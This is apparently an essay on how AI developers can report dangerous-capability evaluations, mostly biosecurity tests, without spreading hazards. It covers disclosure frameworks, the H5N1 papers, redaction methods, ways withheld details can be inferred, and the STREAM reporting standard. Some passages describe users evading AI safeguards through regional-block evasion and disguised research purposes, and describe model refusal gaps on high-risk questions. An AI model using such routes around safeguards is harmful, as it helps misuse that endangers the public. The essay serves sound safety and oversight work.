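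Omissions can also reveal a result. If developers describe reassuring tests at length and alarming ones briefly, a reader can infer an alarming result from a short report. This does little harm when it reveals only the overall finding, since the Forum expects developers to publish the risk level anyway. The greater risk is that an omission reveals details the developer meant to withhold. Suppose the four stages of the invented pathway are well known, and a developer names every stage at which the model made no difference. Readers could then infer that the model made a difference at stage 3, the only stage not named.

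Withholding a stage's name can suggest that the model helps at that stage, and this is hard to avoid. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the model helps at any given stage. The developer always withholds the names of stages where the model helps, and withholds a fraction *q* of the other names. When the reader sees that a name is missing, their estimate for that stage should become 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75*q*). This is 100% if the developer withholds no other names and 40% if it withholds half of them. The estimate stays at 25% only if the developer withholds all the names, including those of stages where the model doesn't help.

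Developers can limit the problem by deciding before they run the tests what they will publish, and making exceptions only for weaknesses they could not have foreseen. This would sacrifice some of the extra openness that the Forum's experts wanted for inability claims, but developers would still publish the sample sizes and grading methods that outsiders need most.

### Openness by default

By contrast, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends maximum transparency by default. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government evaluators. The institute says evaluators should publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

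The institute wants evaluators to withhold three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous contents, lessons from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that could end up in training data. If they withhold a dataset, they should explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps provide invented examples. The institute thinks evaluators would need to withhold a large share of the test to prevent contamination, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar training material. There is still disagreement about how large that share should be.

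Like the Forum, the institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need full details, including the vulnerabilities, because they are the ones who can fix them.

In practice, the two approaches would withhold much of the same material. But under the Forum's approach, someone who wants to publish a detail must first be confident that it is safe, while under the Canadian approach, someone who wants to withhold it must identify a risk. This difference matters most when nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous. Unlike the Forum, the Canadian institute gives no commercial reason for withholding anything.

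### RAND's risk scores

Neither scheme gives an organisation a method for deciding difficult cases. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out one designed for the Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND. Before a project begins, its researchers fill in a short form about any hazardous information it might produce, who could misuse that information, and what good it might do. This usually takes less than half an hour, and projects with no apparent hazard need no further review until the research is under way.

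Researchers on every approved project then answer 16 more questions within eight weeks of starting, or by the midpoint of a shorter project. They repeat both forms at the end, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards. Some of the answers produce two scores from 1 to 5, for the likelihood of misuse and for its consequences. Together, the scores place the project in one of four groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
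|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

A likelihood of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for example, put a project in the intermediate group. The Center's leaders weigh the scores against the benefits, and in difficult cases they consult a board of internal and external experts.

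Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are crude for very unlikely events. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can receive the same likelihood score, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They recommend estimating the expected harm directly when an outcome is unlikely but grave. This is a serious limitation for dangerous-capability evaluations, which mostly concern such outcomes. The organisation also makes the final decision itself. That may be acceptable for a research institute, but an AI company deciding what to publish about its own product has more to gain from withholding information.

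### BioTIER's line between harmless and hazardous biology

Decision-makers also need some way to tell hazardous biology from the ordinary kind. SecureBio has drawn such a line for a different purpose, to test whether AI models refuse the right questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divided 542 questions into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 questions) covers a very narrow range of high-risk topics, such as detailed help with obtaining dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for everyone except specially vetted evaluators.
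- Biomedical DURC (149 questions) covers dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate science with notable potential for misuse. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- Related Biology (144 questions) covers material that models should always answer.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. The sets correspond roughly to private, trusted and public audiences, so a developer could use them to check a draft report. If a paragraph would answer a question in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, it should not be in the public version. Sixty questions in the harmless set ask about general or widely known aspects of risky subjects. They suggest how much detail about virology or biosafety is safe to publish, and they show that the level of detail can matter more than the subject.

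BioTIER is less useful for attention hazards, because it sorts questions about biology, not findings about models. A textbook may name a stage, but it won't report that a current model gets novices through it. Marshall and colleagues faced this problem in their own results. Across 52 models, they found one high-risk theme that most models answered every time. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. The team reported the gap but replaced the theme's name with a code "for safety". Developers can request access to the benchmark from SecureBio to look for the gap in their own models without the public learning where it is.

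Removing an answer from a report may protect very little if an attacker can already get it from a free model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse for general users. However, the team recorded only whether a model gave the requested information, not whether it was correct. A published answer that experts had verified could still be much more useful to an attacker.

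### The H5N1 papers

The main precedent for these decisions is a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States separately altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could advise but had no legal authority over publication.

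In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it wanted the journals to remove the key information needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that authorised researchers would still get all the details. Withholding publicly funded results over dual-use risks after submission had no precedent, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

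The recommendation lasted about three months. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12-to-6 vote in favour of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that May.

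NIH, the US health research agency that had funded both studies, said the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease, and security information. Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health. He told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that his team had been able to explain how few mutations viruses then circulating would need to spread between ferrets.

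Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board had recommended sharing the details with a trusted group, but he said there was no good international system for getting the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. US policy also left little room for such a system. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a 1985 directive on fundamental research that allowed only open publication or classification.

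The reversal therefore gives a developer some reason to set up its trusted channel before it needs one, but it is only weak evidence that redaction was wrong in principle. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible design, in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data inside a secure computing system and can take away only results that have passed a risk check. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for medical records. An AI developer could let outside scientists rescore withheld answers in the same way.

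### The case for caution

The argument for caution starts with the fact that a journal can publish a withheld method later but can't take back one it has already published. The people who would suffer in a pandemic have no say in the decision, and most of them gain little from seeing the method. Even a small chance of a large enough harm can outweigh a real scientific benefit. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the board made this argument in its original recommendation. By January 2012, 340 of 577 people with laboratory-confirmed H5N1 infections had died, or about 59%. Even a much lower death rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread easily.

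People who intend harm read scientific papers. Atanda and colleagues point to al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The programme never carried out an attack, but those who ran it relied on articles published for ordinary scientific reasons.

AI models can now also learn from published data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite tests of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers had left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved after other researchers trained it further on human viruses. This suggests that withholding data can limit what a model learns, at least until someone obtains the data and retrains it. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only a narrow range of newly created pathogen data, leave the vast majority of biological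 data open, and lift restrictions during a major outbreak.

### The case for openness

Those who favour openness can reply that nobody can list in advance everyone who needs a result. They may be vaccine researchers or scientists monitoring wild birds in a country with no seat on the committee, and some will not know that a detail matters until they see it. Secrecy excludes them more reliably than it stops a determined attacker, who may steal the information or work it out independently. In the H5N1 case, two teams reached similar results at about the same time. Classifying such work could also undermine international cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention.

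Openness also helps to correct mistakes about danger. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the reported H5N1 death rate was too high because it counted only severe cases treated in hospital. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that the available infection surveys supported a rate of 30% to 80%. A closed committee might have heard only one of these views. The NSABB voted unanimously in December, but its judgement shifted sharply within months, partly because it heard more from influenza specialists.

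Past reviewers have tended to favor openness. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that they eventually supported publication in disputes over the 1918 influenza virus, H5N1, another bird flu strain, and the synthesis of horsepox. These decisions show what reviewers preferred, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had opposed publication.

The case for openness applies only partly to model reports. The mutations were the main finding of the H5N1 papers, and people monitoring the virus could use them. But hardly anyone needs to see the instructions a chatbot produced to judge whether a safety test was sound. It is harder to decide whether to share threat models, subfields and the names of stages, because they can help both defenders and attackers.

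### A procedure for difficult cases

Navaie proposes that a review committee complete and sign a five-part record whenever researchers want to withhold material. The record covers who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and severe the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will reconsider. The committee should not approve the restriction if any part is missing. The disclosure levels are full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access and delayed release, with no option for permanent secrecy.

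The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the field. For claims that a developer uses to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research. A public log would list the type of material withheld, the disclosure level, the review date and the members who signed. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would hear the challenge.

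A developer could combine this record with RAND's early assessment and the Forum's tiers by asking six questions about each doubtful detail:

1. Who could use it to cause harm? The answer should describe a type of person and what currently stands in that person's way.
2. What does it add to public knowledge? The committee should check textbooks, search engines and freely available models. It should also consider whether publication would confirm something that an attacker could previously only guess.
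3. How severe would the harm be? For unlikely disasters, a rough range of probabilities is more useful than a score from 1 to 5.
4. Would rewording remove the risk? If a more general description serves readers just as well, there is no need to withhold the whole finding.
5. Who decides? At least one person should come from outside the company, and the record should name everyone responsible.
6. When will the committee review the decision? It should set a date, along with any event that would bring the review forward.

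The table applies the questions to three details from the invented example.

| Question | Success counts (4 of 20 and 10 of 20) | Name of stage 3 | The model's answers at stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it? | Nobody, on its own | Someone choosing where to use the model | Someone stuck at that stage |
| What does it add? | The size of the uplift | The link between the model and a particular stage | Instructions that helped people succeed |
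| How severe is the harm? | Negligible | Potentially severe, but indirect | Potentially severe and direct |
| Would rewording help? | Not needed | Yes, the report can refer to "one of four stages" | No |
| Who decides? | The evaluation team | The review committee | The review committee |
| When is the review? | Not needed | After 12 months, or once safeguards block help at that stage | After 12 months, with release only if the risk has fallen |
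| Who may see it? | The public | Trusted networks | The developer and, where necessary, a government agency |

The name of stage 3 is the hardest detail to decide on. It may be familiar to biologists, and BioTIER might class a general question about it as harmless. The hazard comes from publishing the name together with the uplift. The developer could name the four stages without saying where the model helped, or report the uplift without naming the stages. The second option is usually better, because readers need the size of the effect to judge the safety claim. But the developer must then withhold all four names, for the reason given earlier. It should also avoid the number 3 if the stages follow a published sequence, since a reader could identify the stage by counting.

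If the name is withheld, a supplier that could introduce stricter checks at stage 3 might never learn that they are needed. The Forum includes key vendors in its trusted networks, so the committee could send the name to the relevant suppliers. It should keep the list of recipients short, because one of RAND's expert advisers warned that information becomes very difficult to control once it has gone to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

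The public log entry for this decision could read "Names and descriptions of all pathway stages withheld; controlled access; review in 12 months." The signatures below it would make the committee members accountable, but an attacker could also use them to learn who knows the withheld details. There is little evidence yet on how well such committees would decide. Navaie has tried the proposal's scoring rubric on eight published papers, but this tests whether people can apply the rubric consistently, not whether a committee would make good choices about secrecy.

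At the 12-month review, the committee might find that other researchers have published the link between AI help and stage 3. Keeping the name secret would then protect little, and the developer could release it. If nobody else has made the connection and the safeguards still fail at that stage, the committee should renew the restriction and set another review date.

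## Describing a stage in public without reproducing the hazard

In the invented example, the public may see the success counts, but not the name of stage 3 or the model's answers. The public description must let a biologist judge the finding without showing an attacker where the model is useful. Deleting the sensitive words is seldom enough, because the remaining text may have too little detail for the biologist or may still let the attacker work out what is missing.

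### Naming the stage

A report can name the skill a stage requires instead of describing the procedure. McCaslin and colleagues do this in a sample description of an invented benchmark, in which a model reads a short account of a virology experiment and answers questions about what went wrong. They call the skill laboratory troubleshooting, explain that expert consultants often consider it a necessary step towards the harm, and acknowledge that the questions leave out pathogens that people have used as weapons. A reader learns which ability the test measures and why it matters, but not which experiment fails or how to fix it.

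The drawback is that one skill covers a wide range of work. Troubleshooting could mean spotting a contaminated dish or diagnosing the one fault that makes most attempts fail. A number can restore some of the detail. In another sample passage, McCaslin and colleagues estimate that about 30% of a test's questions concern a narrow group of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. Readers then know how far to trust the score without being told the techniques.

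A coarser label names the phase of work that contains the stage. OpenAI's 2024 study used five such labels, including acquisition and formulation, each covering many procedures. These labels show readers whether the model helps early or late on the pathway, which is useful for deciding where to add defences. But they can hide gains at individual steps. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, a report of "no improvement at cloning" would have left out the gains at every step but the last.

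A broad label conceals a stage only if it could refer to several plausible stages. If biologists know that one stage causes nearly all the difficulty in a phase, naming the phase effectively identifies that stage.

### Showing what the test was like

Evaluators can describe a harmless proxy task in full, including the materials, time limit and marking scheme, so other laboratories can repeat the test. Those laboratories still cannot check how well the proxy represents the hazardous task, because the evaluators cannot describe that task in the same detail.

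In a passage Turner quotes, the GPT-6.2 system card describes one such test in some detail. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of "three benign proxy organisms" in a simulated laboratory and to design a two-stage check of the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once it had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility.

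A biologist can tell from this that the test covers a whole project, and that most people would have worse equipment. But the passage doesn't name the organisms, so the biologist can't judge how much harder the same work would be with a dangerous one. Names of harmless organisms are usually safe to print, unless evaluators chose an organism because it closely resembles a particular pathogen, since its name would point to that pathogen. In that case, the writer could say how the proxy task compares with the hazardous one in difficulty and number of steps, and give the names only to trusted readers.

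OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not set a threshold for a concerning result on this test. According to thezvi, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio's tests of the same model showed gains in some areas and losses in others. Without a threshold, a reader cannot tell whether a large improvement is dangerous.

Meta sorted the biology tests for its Code World Model into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of high-risk skills. The high-risk tests follow workflows that lead directly to harmful agents "or to intentional proxies of those agents", and have names such as Meta BioProtocol Proxy. These categories show how close each test comes to real harm without identifying an agent, but they don't show how many questions use harmful agents and how many use proxies. This is an important omission because a score on a harmful agent's workflow is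 direct evidence of a dangerous ability, but a score on a proxy needs a further argument that the skill would transfer. Meta could fix this by publishing the number of questions of each type, which would reveal nothing hazardous.

When the questions are hazardous, the writer can print one with parts removed. McCaslin and colleagues allow heavy redaction in their standard as long as the sample still conveys how complex the task is, and they ask developers to state whether the sample is typical. Outsiders can then gauge the task but cannot check the answer, as with McCaslin and colleagues' own redacted sample.

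The Claude 4 system card shows how much readers can't learn about a test without a sample question. It describes a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" about biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found the results difficult to interpret at that level of detail. They could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, whether the questions were open-ended or had precise answers, or whether a general summary would earn full marks.

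A model that recalls facts may offer little more than a good library, while one that plans around obstacles could replace an expert adviser. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example, even partly redacted, would often show such differences. Publishing one question would also do little to contaminate the test, since the other 32 would remain private.

If even a redacted question is too sensitive, the writer can invent one with the same structure on a harmless subject. For the forged concert tickets described earlier, the question might be: "The hologram foil peels off after an hour. Give three possible causes in order of likelihood, and explain how to test for each." A reader can see that the real test is open-ended and requires the model to diagnose a problem and rank its answers. The example doesn't show whether the real questions are equally hard. Developers could address this by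 writing a small set of harmless questions, giving them to the model and to human experts, and publishing the scores beside those from the real test.

A developer can also describe how it built and checked a private dataset. Meta's private test of software exploitation has 12 basic challenges, of which five are easy, five medium and two hard. Each requires a different exploitation technique or a different way round a defence, and Meta can generate many variants by changing how the program arranges its memory. Each of the four models tested had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge. No model solved more than two challenges, and all the solved challenges were easy.

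Readers can tell from this description that the test is small, that memorising a published solution would not help much, and that more time would probably have made little difference, because Meta found that successful attempts usually finished well before the limit. But they have to trust the difficulty ratings. McCaslin and colleagues therefore prefer concrete facts, such as the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, to general assurances about quality. Even a careful process can produce a bad question, so this technique works best alongside a sample.

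### Reporting how well the model did

Pooled scores combine many answers into one figure, so readers cannot tell which hazardous questions the model answered. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results from BioTIER, the set of biology questions sorted by risk. The model refused 66% of high-risk questions and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best performers refuse over 90% of high-risk questions. These figures show a weakness in the safeguards without showing how to exploit it, but readers also cannot tell whether the failures were scattered or came from one dangerous topic.

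Pooling results across stages can hide a large uplift at one stage. Suppose 20 people with the model and 20 without it attempt each of the four invented stages. The successes without the model are 12, 10, 4 and 16, or 42 of 80. With the model they are 12, 10, 10 and 16, or 48 of 80. The pooled uplift is 7.5 percentage points, although the uplift at stage 3 is 30. Evaluators should therefore pool questions within a stage but report each stage separately, even if they leave the stages unnamed.

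A pooled score also depends on how the evaluators count refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports their scores on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. OpenAI also calculated a score of 85.0% for Rosalind by counting every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training might hide.

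OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%. Rosalind scores below it by one method and above it by the other, so a developer that published a single percentage without the method could make the model appear to be on either side of the threshold.

Comparisons with human experts are often easier to understand than scores. SecureBio reported that a model it tested in April 2026 exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Readers can see why that might be worrying without knowing any details of the questions. By contrast, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

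Scores must be compared on the same test format, and one of the six comparisons did not meet this requirement. The experts had to select every correct answer on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Gemini had to choose only one. Reed and colleagues found that the single-answer format had also hidden progress between two OpenAI models. Both o1 and o3 scored 59% in that format, but when SecureBio later required every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

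A report can also express the size of an effect in time or cost, without describing the method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers how criminals and state-backed groups used the company's models, measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. In one case, an intruder took about three hours to turn a single stolen credential into full control of an organisation's cloud systems. To calculate the uplift, a reader would also need to know how long the same intrusion takes without AI. These figures can also create an attention hazard. The sentence "The model cuts this work from a year to a week" contains no instructions, but it might persuade someone to try.

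### The same finding at three levels

The result at stage 3 could appear in a public report in any of three forms. A version that is too vague might be:

> The model provided limited uplift on some tasks relevant to biological risk. Our experts consider the risk manageable.

A reader cannot tell what "limited" means, whom the model helped, or how many tasks the developer tested. The same two sentences could describe a rise from 20% to 21% or from 20% to 90%.

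A version that is too specific would contain the following:

> [PLACEHOLDER, deliberately not written out: the name of stage 3; the materials and technique; the mistake that made most participants fail; the model's advice that corrected it.]

An adequate version lies between them. The table gives it sentence by sentence, with some extra invented details about the study.

| Sentence in the public report | What a reader can judge from it |
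|---|---|
| "We divided one route to severe biological harm into four stages and tested each with a harmless proxy task." | Whether the developer tested the whole route or could have missed a bottleneck. The reader also knows that the results depend on proxies. |
| "At each stage, we randomly assigned 20 novices to use the model with a search engine and 20 to use a search engine alone." | Whether the comparison was fair, and whether it measured uplift over tools people already have. |
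| "At one stage, 10 of 20 succeeded with the model and 4 of 20 without it, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 58)." | How large and how uncertain the effect is. A statistician can use the counts to recalculate the interval by another method. |
| "At the other three stages the groups did equally well, but we could have missed differences of up to about 30 points." | Whether "no difference" is strong evidence. With groups of 20, it is not. |
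| "After correction for testing four stages, the interval for the one difference we found runs from −6 to 66 points." | Whether the result could be a fluke. |
| "Before the study, we decided that a difference of 20 points at any stage would be concerning." | Whether the developer chose its threshold after seeing the results. |
| "We switched off the model's safeguards and gave participants four hours of training in using it." | Whether refusals or inexperience could have made the model look less helpful. |
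| "We are treating the model as able to help novices on this route, and have released it with filters that block such requests." | Whether the decision follows from the evidence. |
| "We have withheld all four stage names, because they could show attackers where the model is useful. A government agency has them, and we will review this decision in 12 months." | Why details are missing, who has seen them, and when the public might. |

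Readers of this version have enough detail to argue with the developer's conclusions, whereas readers of the vague version could only accept or reject the developer's opinion. One critic might argue that the filters are premature because the corrected interval includes zero. Another might argue that the filters should also cover the other three stages, because a study this small could have missed serious help there.

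The adequate version still doesn't let the public judge how closely the proxy at the affected stage resembles the hazardous task. Someone who has seen both would have to vouch for the resemblance.

### Describing misuse without names

Reports on real misuse raise the same problem, with the added difficulty that they concern real people. Anthropic's threat report has 154 pages and includes five biological cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the company did not name the researchers or institutions it had blocked. The summary WDBO carried describes one case only as a request for help making a virus more harmful.

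The report gives more detail about how users got past Anthropic's controls. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes users who evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Other developers can look for the same behaviour without knowing which virus was involved. Leaving out the users' names also protects scientists who may have been doing legitimate work. But outsiders cannot check whether the work was legitimate, and the scientists are unlikely to defend themselves in public against a report that does not name them.

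In its cybersecurity cases, Anthropic gives attackers code names and describes most victims by type, such as an airline or an energy company. But it names the malicious software, because defenders need the names to search their own systems. The writer therefore has to decide whether to include each detail in a report based on who would use it.

### How safe statements combine

Anthropic's report also shows that leaving out a name does not always hide it. The report does not name the group behind a case in Yemen involving software for conventional weapons, but The New York Times concluded from the context that it was the Houthi militia. A country and a type of activity can identify a group when few groups fit both. The harm from this inference may be small, but readers could identify a pathogen or a laboratory technique in the same way.

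Suppose, for example, that biologists know the four stages of the invented pathway well, and the public report includes two further facts about the stage where the model helped.

| Statement | Stages that fit |
|---|---|
| "Participants worked in a laboratory." | 2 and 3 |
| "The test lasted three weeks." | 3 and 4 |
| Both statements together | 3 |

Each statement alone leaves two possible stages, so a reviewer checking them one at a time might approve both. The reviewer should keep a running list of the stages that fit everything published so far, including facts from outside the report. For instance, if another study has found that about 20% of novices succeed at a named stage, the count of 4 in 20 becomes a clue to which stage was tested. The developer could then publish the 30-point difference with a rough baseline, such as "fewer than half succeeded without the model", and give the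 exact counts to trusted readers, though the public could no longer calculate the ratio.

A published total can also reveal a withheld result. Suppose the developer withholds the result for stage 3 but publishes the results for the other stages (12, 10 and 16 successes with the model) and the total of 48. The published results add up to 38, so anyone can work out that the missing one is 10. This also works when the total and the parts appear in different documents, so a developer and an outside evaluator that both publish results on one model need to compare drafts.

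Differences between editions of a report can also reveal sensitive details. If the spring edition names all four stages and the autumn edition names only three, a reader who compares them will immediately see which stage is sensitive. Some readers do compare versions of published documents. thezvi noticed that OpenAI had softened the wording of a passage on AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day. ConductAtlas (2026), a public service that compares dated copies of documents, recorded that OpenAI had removed one reference and replaced one link in its GPT-5 system card between 2 and 5 September 2026.

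Comparing two versions of a report can reveal what the developer removed, but developers still have to edit reports to correct errors. On 30 October 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI lowered a SecureBio score in the GPT-6 Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. OpenAI could explain that change openly. When an edit removes a hazard, the developer can rewrite the whole passage at the same level of generality and note that it did so for safety, so that comparing the versions does not isolate one word. Rewriting cannot protect a fact that someone has already copied, so the most important check is the one before first publication.

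The pattern of redactions can also reveal the important step. The sample question from McCaslin and colleagues uses the label "redacted pathogen" in the question but "redacted viral pathogen" in the answer. Combined with the instruction to assume a high-containment laboratory, the extra word considerably shortens the list of candidates. This reveals nothing hazardous because the question is invented, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with a real one. Using identical labels throughout would prevent it.

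The length of a redaction can also reveal a stage's importance. If a report removes about 100 words from each of three stage descriptions and 600 from the fourth, readers will guess that the fourth stage is significant. Giving only the total, about 900 words, would still show how demanding the test was.

A developer can test a draft by giving it to several biologists who are cleared to know which stage the model helped with but have not been told. They should also have the earlier editions and any reports by outside evaluators, and each should work alone to guess the stage. If the draft leaks nothing and each of five biologists has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, four or more will be right only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be a strong reason to rewrite the draft. Even one correct answer deserves attention if the biologist can explain which statements led to it.

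## What the reporting standards ask for

A draft that hides stage 3 can still omit facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the number of test questions. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing the draft with a reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the source of the redacted question discussed earlier, for this purpose. It covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so developers need other guidance for human uplift studies and for cybersecurity.

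### How STREAM was made

One of STREAM's co-authors, Luca Righetti, had written a checklist for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each built on it separately, then merged their drafts. After outside experts commented, the team devised a scoring system and tried it on several existing model reports. Five people also scored two recent reports with a near-final version, and the team then reworded some criteria. McCaslin and colleagues don't say how often the five agreed, although under STREAM, developers should report a figure for agreement between graders when people grade a test.

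The team set four goals before drafting the standard. Developers should be able to meet it only by giving useful information. Meeting it should take little more work than running a rigorous evaluation, and should not require disclosing hazardous or proprietary information. Different reviewers should usually give the same grade.

STREAM counts only what appears in the model report itself. If a benchmark's paper includes human experts' scores, a developer that uses the benchmark gets no credit for those scores unless its own report repeats them. This rule gives readers the evidence in one place, but it also brings together any clues to a withheld stage.

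STREAM also grades only how a test is reported, so a developer that ran a poor test and described it fully would score well. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### The 28 criteria and the three grades

| Group | Criteria | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat model; the scores that would show the capability to be present or absent; a sample question and answer |
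| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format; who wrote and checked the answer key; for open-ended tests, who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards active; the methods used to bring out the model's full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
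| Baseline performance | 5 | Human participants, their scores and their working conditions, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; what would have changed it; a short-term forecast; the time allowed for review; any disagreements |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only if people graded the answers and three only if a model did, and none of these six applies to a multiple-choice test. Of the five baseline criteria, three apply to tests with a human comparison and two to tests without one. So a test graded by one method has to meet between 19 and 23 criteria.

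Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further items for full credit. A report earns 1 point if it meets the minimum and includes all or most of the further items, 0.5 if it meets the minimum but lacks other important information, and 0 if it falls short of the minimum. Graders score each test separately, except on results interpretation, which they score once for all the chemical and biological tests.

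To meet the minimum for the uncertainty criterion, a developer has to report a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, though error bars on a chart are enough. Full credit also requires the number of runs and a clearly labelled figure for the interval. A developer that reports ten runs but no such measure scores 0, because meeting a full-credit requirement doesn't make up for missing the minimum.

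McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They included the half point to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith. An average score can therefore mislead. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has 20 criteria, so a report that satisfied 19 of them would score 95%, even if the missing one was to state what test result would have caused concern.

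### Criteria that connect a test to a harmful pathway

The minimum standard on threat models requires a report to state the type of actor, the misuse vector (for instance, whether the concern is known or novel pathogens) and the AI capabilities that would help. For full credit, the report must also link each test to a specific threat model, justify the test as a measure of the capability, and mention any major difference from real conditions. None of this requires the developer to name a stage. In the invented example, the developer could call the capability "practical laboratory skill" and still earn the full point if it explained how that skill would help the actor.

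Readers can't interpret a score unless they know which scores would matter. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish results that "rule in" a capability, giving high confidence that the model has it, from results that "rule out" one. Easy tests are better for ruling out, because a model that fails an easy test would probably also fail the harder real task. Passing an easy test proves little. In a sample passage, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score only leads to further testing. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it chose the threshold before or after running the test.

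A developer can get full credit without giving a threshold if it states that the test played no significant part in its safety assessment. That is reasonable for a minor test. But a developer that said this about every test would have trouble meeting another criterion, under which it must explain how specific tests contributed to the overall conclusion.

The elicitation criteria matter because a low score can rule out a capability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. At a minimum, the report must describe the prompts, the tools, any supporting software (scaffolding) and how the testers sampled the model's answers. For full credit, it must include details such as sample prompts and limits on time or length. It must also list the safeguards that were active and state whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit on safeguards, it must describe how much effort the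 testers made, perhaps in hours, and how far refusals affected the result.

Another of STREAM's samples shows how much elicitation can change a score. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when the testers also allow more resources and keep the best of five answers. If this were the troubleshooting test with the 60% threshold, the developer could rule out expert-level skill at 47.3% or 52.6%, but not at 63.7%. The fairest figure depends on the threat model, because a novice may not be able to tell which of five answers is best.

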